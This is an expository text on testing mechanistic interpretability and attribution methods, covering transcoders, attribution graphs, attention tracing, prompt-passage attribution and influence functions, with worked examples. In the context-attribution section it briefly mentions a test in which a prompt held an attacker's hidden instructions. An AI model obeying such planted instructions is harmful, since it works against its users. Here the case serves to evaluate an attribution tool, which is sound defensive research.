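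Finally, the edit should leave other behaviour unchanged. On randomly chosen unrelated facts, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, so this test barely distinguished the methods. Testing closely related subjects separated them much more clearly. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle. The model rated the original answer for such neighbours as more likely than the new one 78% of the time before editing, 75% after ROME and 40% after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that ROME makes a targeted change, but it supports a claim about where the fact is stored only if equally strong edits elsewhere in the model cause more damage. Researchers should test both neighbouring facts and unrelated abilities, and compare each score with the unedited model's.

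## Validating attribution graphs built from replacement models

The ablations and edits described so far change the language model itself. An attribution graph instead describes a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate the language model, so even a completely accurate graph of the replacement can be wrong about the original model.

### Transcoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to read. A transcoder replaces an MLP's neurons with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

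$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and $\hat y$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. The encoder weights determine what activates each feature, and the decoder weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study several circuits, including greater-than.

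Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs from cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $a^k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the estimate for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

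Training minimises the error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. When several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, this design lets one feature represent the whole chain. On one analogy prompt, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover a single layer.

### Why an exact match is not evidence

The full replacement model replaces every MLP's output with the transcoder's estimate. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. Even so, errors in early layers add up.

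To study one prompt, they therefore build a *local* replacement model. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, and add an error term $e = y - \hat y$ to each estimate. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, because $\hat y + e = y$ whatever the transcoder outputs. If the true output is 5, the error term is 2 when the transcoder gives 3, and 45 when it gives −40. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well, so an exact match on that prompt is no evidence about the mechanism.

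### Edge weights and influence

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}\big)^{\mathsf T} J_{\ell}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and the sum covers the layers to which $s$ writes before $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from that layer to the place where $t$ reads it. Freezing makes this step linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from a bias.

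Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and writes $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.5, 1)$ at the next, and the encoder of $t$ is $(1, 0.5)$. If both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, the edge weight is $2\times(1+1)=4$. If $t$ is at a later token and a single head moves both vectors there, scaled by its attention weight of 0.6 but otherwise unchanged, the edge weight is $0.6\times4=2.4$.

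Most features act through others, so the researcher also needs the effect over longer paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with targets in the rows and sources in the columns, then $A^2$ covers the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

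For example, suppose a token embedding feeds a feature with an edge of 2, while the output receives 1 from the embedding and −3 from the feature. With the nodes in the order embedding, feature, output, the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0.25&0.75&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 1&0.75&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding's influence on the output is 1, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.75 passes through the feature. Influence omits the minus sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the answer. Two paths that cancel each other also count as influential, even though removing their common source would change nothing.

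### What the graph scores measure

If an error term supplies 40% of that feature's input, the embedding's influence on the output falls to $0.25 + 0.75\times0.6 = 0.70$, and the error term has the other 0.30. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, here 0.70. The *completeness score* penalizes error terms less. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence. The output gets all of its input from the embedding and the feature, while the feature gets 60% of its input from the embedding, so the score is $(1\times1 + 0.75\times0.6)/1.75 = 0.83$.

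One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, for a sentence ending in "telephone", had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. These figures come from a single prompt, though other papers can easily be read as if such scores applied to a method in general. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that the newer transcoders are better.

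Scores also depend on pruning, which removes nodes with little influence to make the graph readable. On an acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Researchers then usually group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and show only some of them, so the diagram in a paper explains less than the full graph's score suggests.

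A low score is a useful warning that the graph may be missing part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues analyzed a model's refusal of a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. A high score means that the error terms are small, but the features may still compute the output differently from the original model.

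### Perturbing the original model

Researchers test an attribution graph's mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the internals of the original model and checking whether the effects match those the graph predicts. Perturbing only the local replacement model does not test faithfulness because, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out, the graph is derived from that model and agrees with it by definition.

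The usual intervention changes a feature's activation from $z$ to $z'$ and adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the original MLP's output, as in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). In a well-known example, researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a California-related one, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the original model produces the answer even though the features come from the transcoder.

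Ameisen and colleagues ran three larger tests. First, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the output distribution. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

They then compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of ablating that feature in the original model. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs help find important connections. But the test ignored signs, so it counted a connection as correct even if the graph implied that one feature strengthened another when it actually suppressed it. *DifFRACT* ran a related test on an image generator and found a similar level of agreement.

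The third test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the results at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2-2\times0.8=0.4$, so the replacement model's response was probably about the right size, with most of the error in its direction. Over more layers, the directions drifted further apart and the sizes could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction.

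### Which successes are nearly automatic

If a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting the answer, then suppressing A with attention frozen will almost always reduce B, because the edge weight is the overlap between what A writes and what B reads. Ameisen and colleagues say this result comes "for free". The informative measurements are the changes in C and the answer, which depend on how the original MLPs respond to the suppression.

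In the addition example "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly separated the final digit from the size, but it didn't reliably predict which digit would replace the old one.

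The experimenters also had a lot of freedom in how they intervened on features. They usually set features to the negative of their normal values instead of zero, and one group of features in the acronym example had a clear effect only at −5 times its normal value. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Both choices are defensible because any one feature may capture only part of a concept, but they make it easier to confirm a graph.

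### A memorisation feature the model lacks

We can see how a transcoder goes wrong when we know what the original network computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that takes the absolute value of each input number separately, with two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on $p$ and output $p$, although the network processes that input like any other. The extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because $p$ then activates one feature instead of three. The problem grew with the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

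Suppose the memorisation feature writes $p$ times $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, and no other feature is active. For the input $p$, it correctly gives 1 for each of the first three numbers. If we lower $x_2$ to 0.8, the real network gives $(1, 0.8, 1)$, but the feature gives $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$.

A graph for $p$ would have no error terms and a perfect replacement score. Ablating the feature would also have the predicted effect, because it would remove the right amount from the output. The mistake would show up only if the input were changed.

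Olah's proposed remedy compares Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers, the real network's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorisation feature's has ones everywhere. Six entries differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6. Jacobian matching adds this quantity to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

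Calculating both tables in full would take a lot of compute, so the method multiplies each by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average. In the toy network, the method removed the memorisation feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah describes the work as preliminary and mentions two difficulties. The transcoder could learn features that are barely active but have steep gradients, which would improve the match without improving the mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain many small effects unrelated to that concept. Language models do memorise some text, so a memorisation feature isn't always a mistake.

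### Comparing transcoders with real neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the Jacobian comparison in real language models. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. Nearly all of this similarity came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. These features alone scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored about 0.05.

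The other features were also less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with a million features from a different random seed, only about 22,000 of them reappeared, and about half of those were neuron features. A graph built from the rest could look quite different after retraining, even if the language model hadn't changed. (As random baselines showed, an easily described feature isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.)

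By Olah's argument, we should expect some of the mismatch from any sparse description, and the study measured only small changes around each input, without interventions, so the low similarity doesn't mean that 70% of the transcoder is wrong. Transcoders also detected word pairs that single neurons missed. For 1,500 common pairs, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right pair 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the original model represents such features.

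Shabalin and Piotrowski's results make neurons a serious alternative to transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that thresholded neurons did worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but after they trained one linear map to correct the output of the most active neurons, the neuron-based replacement matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of the transcoders' advantage in reconstruction therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

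### A skipped step in a Boolean network

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, by leaving out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

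The second MLP combines them in one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i = 1$. If only one of the XORs is true, $e+f+g+h = 1$ and $i = 0$.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both MLPs perfectly on all 16 inputs but used no features in the second layer. Its eight working features were in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The corresponding graph runs directly from the inputs to the answer. A single-layer transcoder for the second MLP, which receives only that MLP's input, learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as the real network does.

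If we intervene by setting $e$ to zero for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the real network's answer drops from 1 to $\text{ReLU}(1-1)=0$. The cross-layer graph wrongly implies that the answer will stay at 1, since it has no edge from $e$ to $i$.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors, so writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers gives a joint length of $\sqrt4=2$, whereas the separate lengths add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, adding more outputs to it can therefore increase the penalty less than activating new features later. Ameisen and colleagues recognised the same risk in a graph that collapsed a chain of "Copenhagen" features into the first layer and hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features might reinforce each other.

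### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If the penalty has the same effect in language models, cross-layer transcoders should use more features in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained together in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance wasn't a property of GPT-2's activations.

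In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers in the single-layer graphs. This comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder, so the difference may not be entirely due to the architecture.

The two kinds of graph also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues a passage from the MIT software licence with "sell". The single-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence, and pushed it towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested that the model simply looks up memorised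 text. The interventions are good evidence that the verb features matter, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the single-layer transcoder could have added steps that the model doesn't perform.

In comments on the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean network on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful, but replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still take different steps, as two methods of multiplication do. The case of $e$ also shows that a skipped step can lead to a wrong prediction on a familiar input if someone intervenes inside the network.

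Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty encourages such omissions in general, though they accepted they needed more cases. Their preferred fix was to penalise each layer's decoder separately. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed, so it isn't clear that the fix works.

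Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call this evidence preliminary. A feature that several layers really compute together would also not resemble any single neuron.

### Greater-than in an attribution graph

Another test uses a well-studied circuit. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and made an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The full replacement model matched GPT-2's top token 59% of the time.

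The graph broadly matched the circuit Hanna and colleagues found. Most of the important features carried information from the start year to the end of the sentence, and several of the strongest raised the logits of later years. Goodfire found these features without designing any interventions for this task.

But the details differed. One of the strongest features promoted years above about 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after a start year of 90. Other features worked for only a few start years, and one only for 11. A fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found features that promoted even numbers after odd ones, multiples of five, and numbers ending in 2, none of which has a clear counterpart in the published circuit.

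Goodfire cites the vertical stripes in its plots of start year against predicted year as a similarity to Hanna and colleagues' neurons. This is weak evidence, because any component that writes one fixed pattern would produce stripes. Neither a single feature nor a single neuron can move its cutoff with the start year, so a fairer test would be to add up the selected features, as Hanna and colleagues did with neurons, and see whether their combined cutoff moves.

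The features' locations are also hard to compare. Going by their index numbers, the nine features that Goodfire describes are all in layers 7 to 9, but MLP 10 made the largest direct contribution in the published circuit. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to MLP 10's output from earlier layers, so this difference might reflect the transcoder's design more than GPT-2's computation.

Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many, which could explain some of the narrow or irrelevant features. Goodfire also measured what each feature writes but did not test what happens when it is removed. The replication shows that the graph leads to relevant features, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses them to compare years.

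### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs discussed so far show what information attention heads move, but not why the heads attend where they do. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that "Sally" features at the earlier token promote the answer "Sally". It doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph shows the model copying that letter but not how it identified the correct option.

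Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the token doing the looking (the query) and the token it looks at (the key). If we write the two streams as sums of features, $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; u_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

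plus terms for biases and errors. With activations of 2 and 3 and an interaction of 0.5, a pair of features adds 3 to the score. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

For the "Sally" prompt, important heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the heads' input at "Sally" made the model give other typical aunts' names. The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads.

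Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' input switched the attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the reasonable guess that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

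The method still doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other tokens. Attention weights depend on the tokens' relative scores, so a pair of features that raises every token's score equally has no effect. The method also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, because the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Using sparse autoencoders makes attention easier to trace, but the steps through MLPs are no longer linear.

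*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, hosts a tool that builds graphs with learned replacements for attention layers as well. These replacements need the same validation as transcoders, since they can also give the right output by different steps from the original model's.

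Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

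### The perturbation tests a graph needs

Each kind of error calls for a different intervention in the original model.

| Possible error | Intervention | Result that counts against the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A multi-step path is wrong | Suppress the first feature and measure the later ones and the answer | The later features don't change, or change in the wrong direction |
| A feature has memorised an input | Change one part of the MLP's input slightly | The transcoder's output changes differently from the MLP's |
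| The graph skips a step | Stop the later MLP from reading what the earlier one wrote | The later MLP no longer writes what the graph attributes to the early feature |
| Attention does the important work | Repeat a successful test with attention free to change | The effect disappears or reverses |

Before the first test, the researcher should write down the expected sign and rough size of each effect, and use separate prompts to choose the layers and intervention strength. If that isn't practical, the researcher should report results for every setting tried, including zero ablation. Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments show why the later steps need separate tests. Changing a planned rhyme altered the line, but the new wording didn't clearly lead up to the new rhyme.

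The control should be a set of random features matched to the chosen ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same number of features, with the same distribution over layers, and draws them from outside all the labelled groups. Ideally, intervening on either set would also change the residual stream by the same amount, because a larger change could have a larger effect whatever the features represent.

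Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with a second transcoder trained from another seed, and preferably also with single-layer transcoders or neurons. Their features won't match one to one, so the researcher has to compare the graphs' predictions. If one graph has a direct path and the other has an intermediate step, as in the licence example, the researcher can block that step in the original model and see which prediction is right.

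## Checking traces to the prompt and to the training data

Attribution methods can also trace an answer to something outside the network, such as a passage in the prompt or an example in the training data. A researcher can test such a trace by removing the passage or example and checking whether the answer changes. Removing a passage takes one more run of the model, but removing a training example requires retraining the model.

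### Supporting an answer and causing it

Suppose a model says that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, and the prompt contains an article with that figure. The article supports the answer, but the model may have learned the figure in training and would have given the same answer without the article. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports an answer and contributive if it helped to produce it. A passage that the model misreads can contribute to a wrong answer without supporting it.

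A convincing citation is not evidence that the model used the cited text. Anyone can read the source to check whether it supports the model's output, but testing whether it caused that output requires an intervention.

### Deleting passages from the prompt

Leave-one-out deletion removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. For a prompt $C$, a question $Q$ and an answer $R$, the score of passage $s$ is

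$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q)$$

If deleting a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Deleting one passage at a time from the prompt gives misleading scores when two passages contain the same information. Suppose both give a museum's opening time as nine, and the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.9 if the prompt includes either or both passages and 0.1 if it includes neither. Deleting one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score zero, although the model relies on them. The answer is overdetermined, as it is when either of two paths in a network can produce it.

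Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of passages instead. Their method keeps each passage with a probability of one half, measures the probability $p$ of the original answer, and converts it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After repeating this, it fits a linear surrogate, which is a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from the passages kept:

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

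Here $v_j$ is 1 if the prompt keeps passage $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_j$ is the passage's score. Lasso, the fitting procedure, favours weights of zero, which suits this task because most answers depend on only a few passages. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

For the museum prompt, an ordinary least-squares fit to the four possible combinations gives each passage a weight of 2.2.

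| Passages kept | Probability of "nine" | Log-odds | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| First only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

The surrogate finds both passages, but it wrongly predicts that deleting just one would lower the log-odds. It would also miss the passages if there were many copies. With ten copies, a random deletion has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all of them, so there is a 97% chance that none of 32 deletions would, in which case every copy would score about zero.

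Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail in such cases and suggest testing it on random deletions that were not used to fit it. But those deletions would probably also leave a copy in the prompt, so it makes sense to group passages that say the same thing and delete each group together.

On three question-answering and summarisation datasets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, the prompt contained an attacker's hidden instructions, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. This test is useful because we know what caused the answer when such an attack succeeds.

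Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If we remove "Charlie lives in New York" from a prompt that has just mentioned John, "He sometimes visits San Francisco" then refers to John. Editing the passage instead of deleting it avoids this. If we change "nine" to "ten" in both museum passages, a model that relies on them should answer "ten".

Some methods take less compute than running the model dozens of times for each answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, for instance by using a smaller model in place of the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use attention weights to predict the effects of deletions. Researchers can test either method on the prompts of interest by comparing its estimates with the effects of a sample of real deletions.

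In long conversations, the model may have restated the information since it first appeared. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) found that ordinary attribution tends to stop at the nearest assistant message. It recovered 11–38% of the original sources, while tracing each intermediate message back in turn recovered 82–94%. But language models produced nearly all of the reference answers by reading the transcripts, so these figures measure agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from. A direct test would change the early message and regenerate every later one.

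### Predicting whether an answer came from memory

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. They first checked whether the model could name a person, place or other entity without seeing the relevant Wikipedia passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to use its memory. Otherwise, they left the name in.

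The best probes had F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, of 0.95–0.96 on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result. A linear probe was also at least 94% accurate on two other question-answering datasets without further training.

In the probe's training data, however, an answer came from the prompt exactly when the prompt contained it and the model didn't already know it. The probe could therefore have learned to detect where the answer came from, whether the prompt contained it, or whether the model knew it. To separate these possibilities, Boer and colleagues took questions that the models could answer from memory and added an unrelated paragraph that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a non-linear probe's fell to 0.541.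 Some of the apparent errors may be correct, since the model could have copied the answer from the paragraph.

When a model could use either the prompt or its training data, the probe assigned 87.1% of answers to the prompt. Boer and colleagues conclude that the models prefer the prompt, but this relies on the probe being right when nobody knows the true source. Changing the name in the passage would provide an independent check, because if the answer changes too, the model was using the passage.

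As with the earlier probes, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects to choose a source. To test whether it does, a researcher could give the model a passage that contradicts its memory, patch in the activation's component along the probe's direction from a run that relied on memory, and see whether the answer switches.

### Influence functions

Retraining a language model without each training example in turn would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss, and we then give one example $z$ slightly more weight. The best weights shift in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$, by an amount that depends on how quickly the average loss rises. For any measure $f$ of the model, the rate of change is

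$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

Suppose a model has one weight, with $\nabla L(z) = -1$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla f = 3$. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is $-3\times\tfrac12\times(-1) = 1.5$. In a data set of 1,000 examples, duplicating $z$ should raise $f$ by about $1.5/1000 = 0.0015$, and removing it should lower $f$ by the same amount.

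The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change to the training data is small. Language models rarely meet the first condition, and removing a tenth of the data is not a small change. $H$ is also too large to compute. The part of it for a single 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix would have a trillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. A high influence score is therefore a prediction about retraining that may be wrong.

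### Testing the scores by retraining

The direct test is to remove the highest-ranked training examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with a run that removes the same number of examples at random. The researcher can also duplicate the top examples and compare that with duplicating random ones. Each run should use the same settings and data order. Repeating the runs with several random sets shows how much the result varies by chance.

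The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores on many subsets of the data instead of only the top of the ranking. The researcher retrains the model on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and measures $f$ each time. The predicted result for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores $\tau(z)$, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the measurements:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_i)\big\},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_i}\tau(z)\big\}\Big)$$

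For example, suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Measured result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 0.9 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.6 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.7 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.2 |

The scores put the middle two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. Perfect predictions would give 1, and random scores would give about 0. The same measure works for prompt passages, with each retraining replaced by a run with some passages deleted. It also misses the influence of repeated information, because a random half of the data will usually still contain a copy.

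In *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), the best method had an LDS of 0.641 on a small transformer, compared with 0.001 for random scores. On Pythia-160M, the methods were indistinguishable from one another. Retraining is noisy, which limits the LDS that even perfect attribution scores can reach.

### Tracing attention heads to training samples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to rank training samples by how much they helped particular attention heads develop, then tested the rankings by retraining. They studied two kinds of head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. An induction head continues repeated text, so if "A B" appeared earlier, it makes "B" more likely after the next "A". A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

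For $f$, they used a measure of the head's own behaviour, such as how much an induction head raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They calculated gradients and second derivatives with respect to that head's weights only, then scored every sample from the period in which the head developed, between 0.7 and 1.2 million samples per head.

The retraining runs either blocked the model from learning from the top-ranked samples or inserted extra copies of them. The runs for the induction head in the 14M model used 100,000 of 1,024,000 samples. Removing top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating them made the heads develop faster. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect.

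Chen and colleagues show these effects as training curves and give exact figures for a related experiment with synthetic text. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense, so the researchers had a language model identify the patterns and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score, which measures attention to the right earlier token, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14M model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the 160M model. The relative gains across the four models were 10–16%. These gains are measured against ordinary training, not against training with random text added, and the figures have no error bars.

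Several controls make the main result more convincing:

- Text matched to the top samples on repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area had a weaker effect, so simple repetition doesn't fully explain the result.
- The rankings were similar across random seeds.
- Samples chosen for one induction head in the 14M model had roughly ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on most other heads. Retraining with them also changed the other induction heads.
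- Removing the target head from the retrained models lowered the right answer's logit by amounts that followed the same order as the induction scores.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that the top samples affect how quickly the heads develop, a weaker claim than theirs that the samples are necessary. Models trained without those samples eventually reached similar scores, and induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. Models can therefore learn the same skill from much of the remaining data.

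Measuring only one head after retraining can also miss changes in other heads. In the 160M model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so it helps to measure every head. The method can also miss samples that affect a head indirectly. For example, an induction head relies on earlier previous-token heads, but its influence scores cover only its own weights.

The models' in-context learning, measured by how much better they predict late tokens than early ones, rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could explain both changes. Repetitive text might teach the model to use context in other ways. Removing the induction heads from the retrained models would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

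### Comparing the trace with text matching

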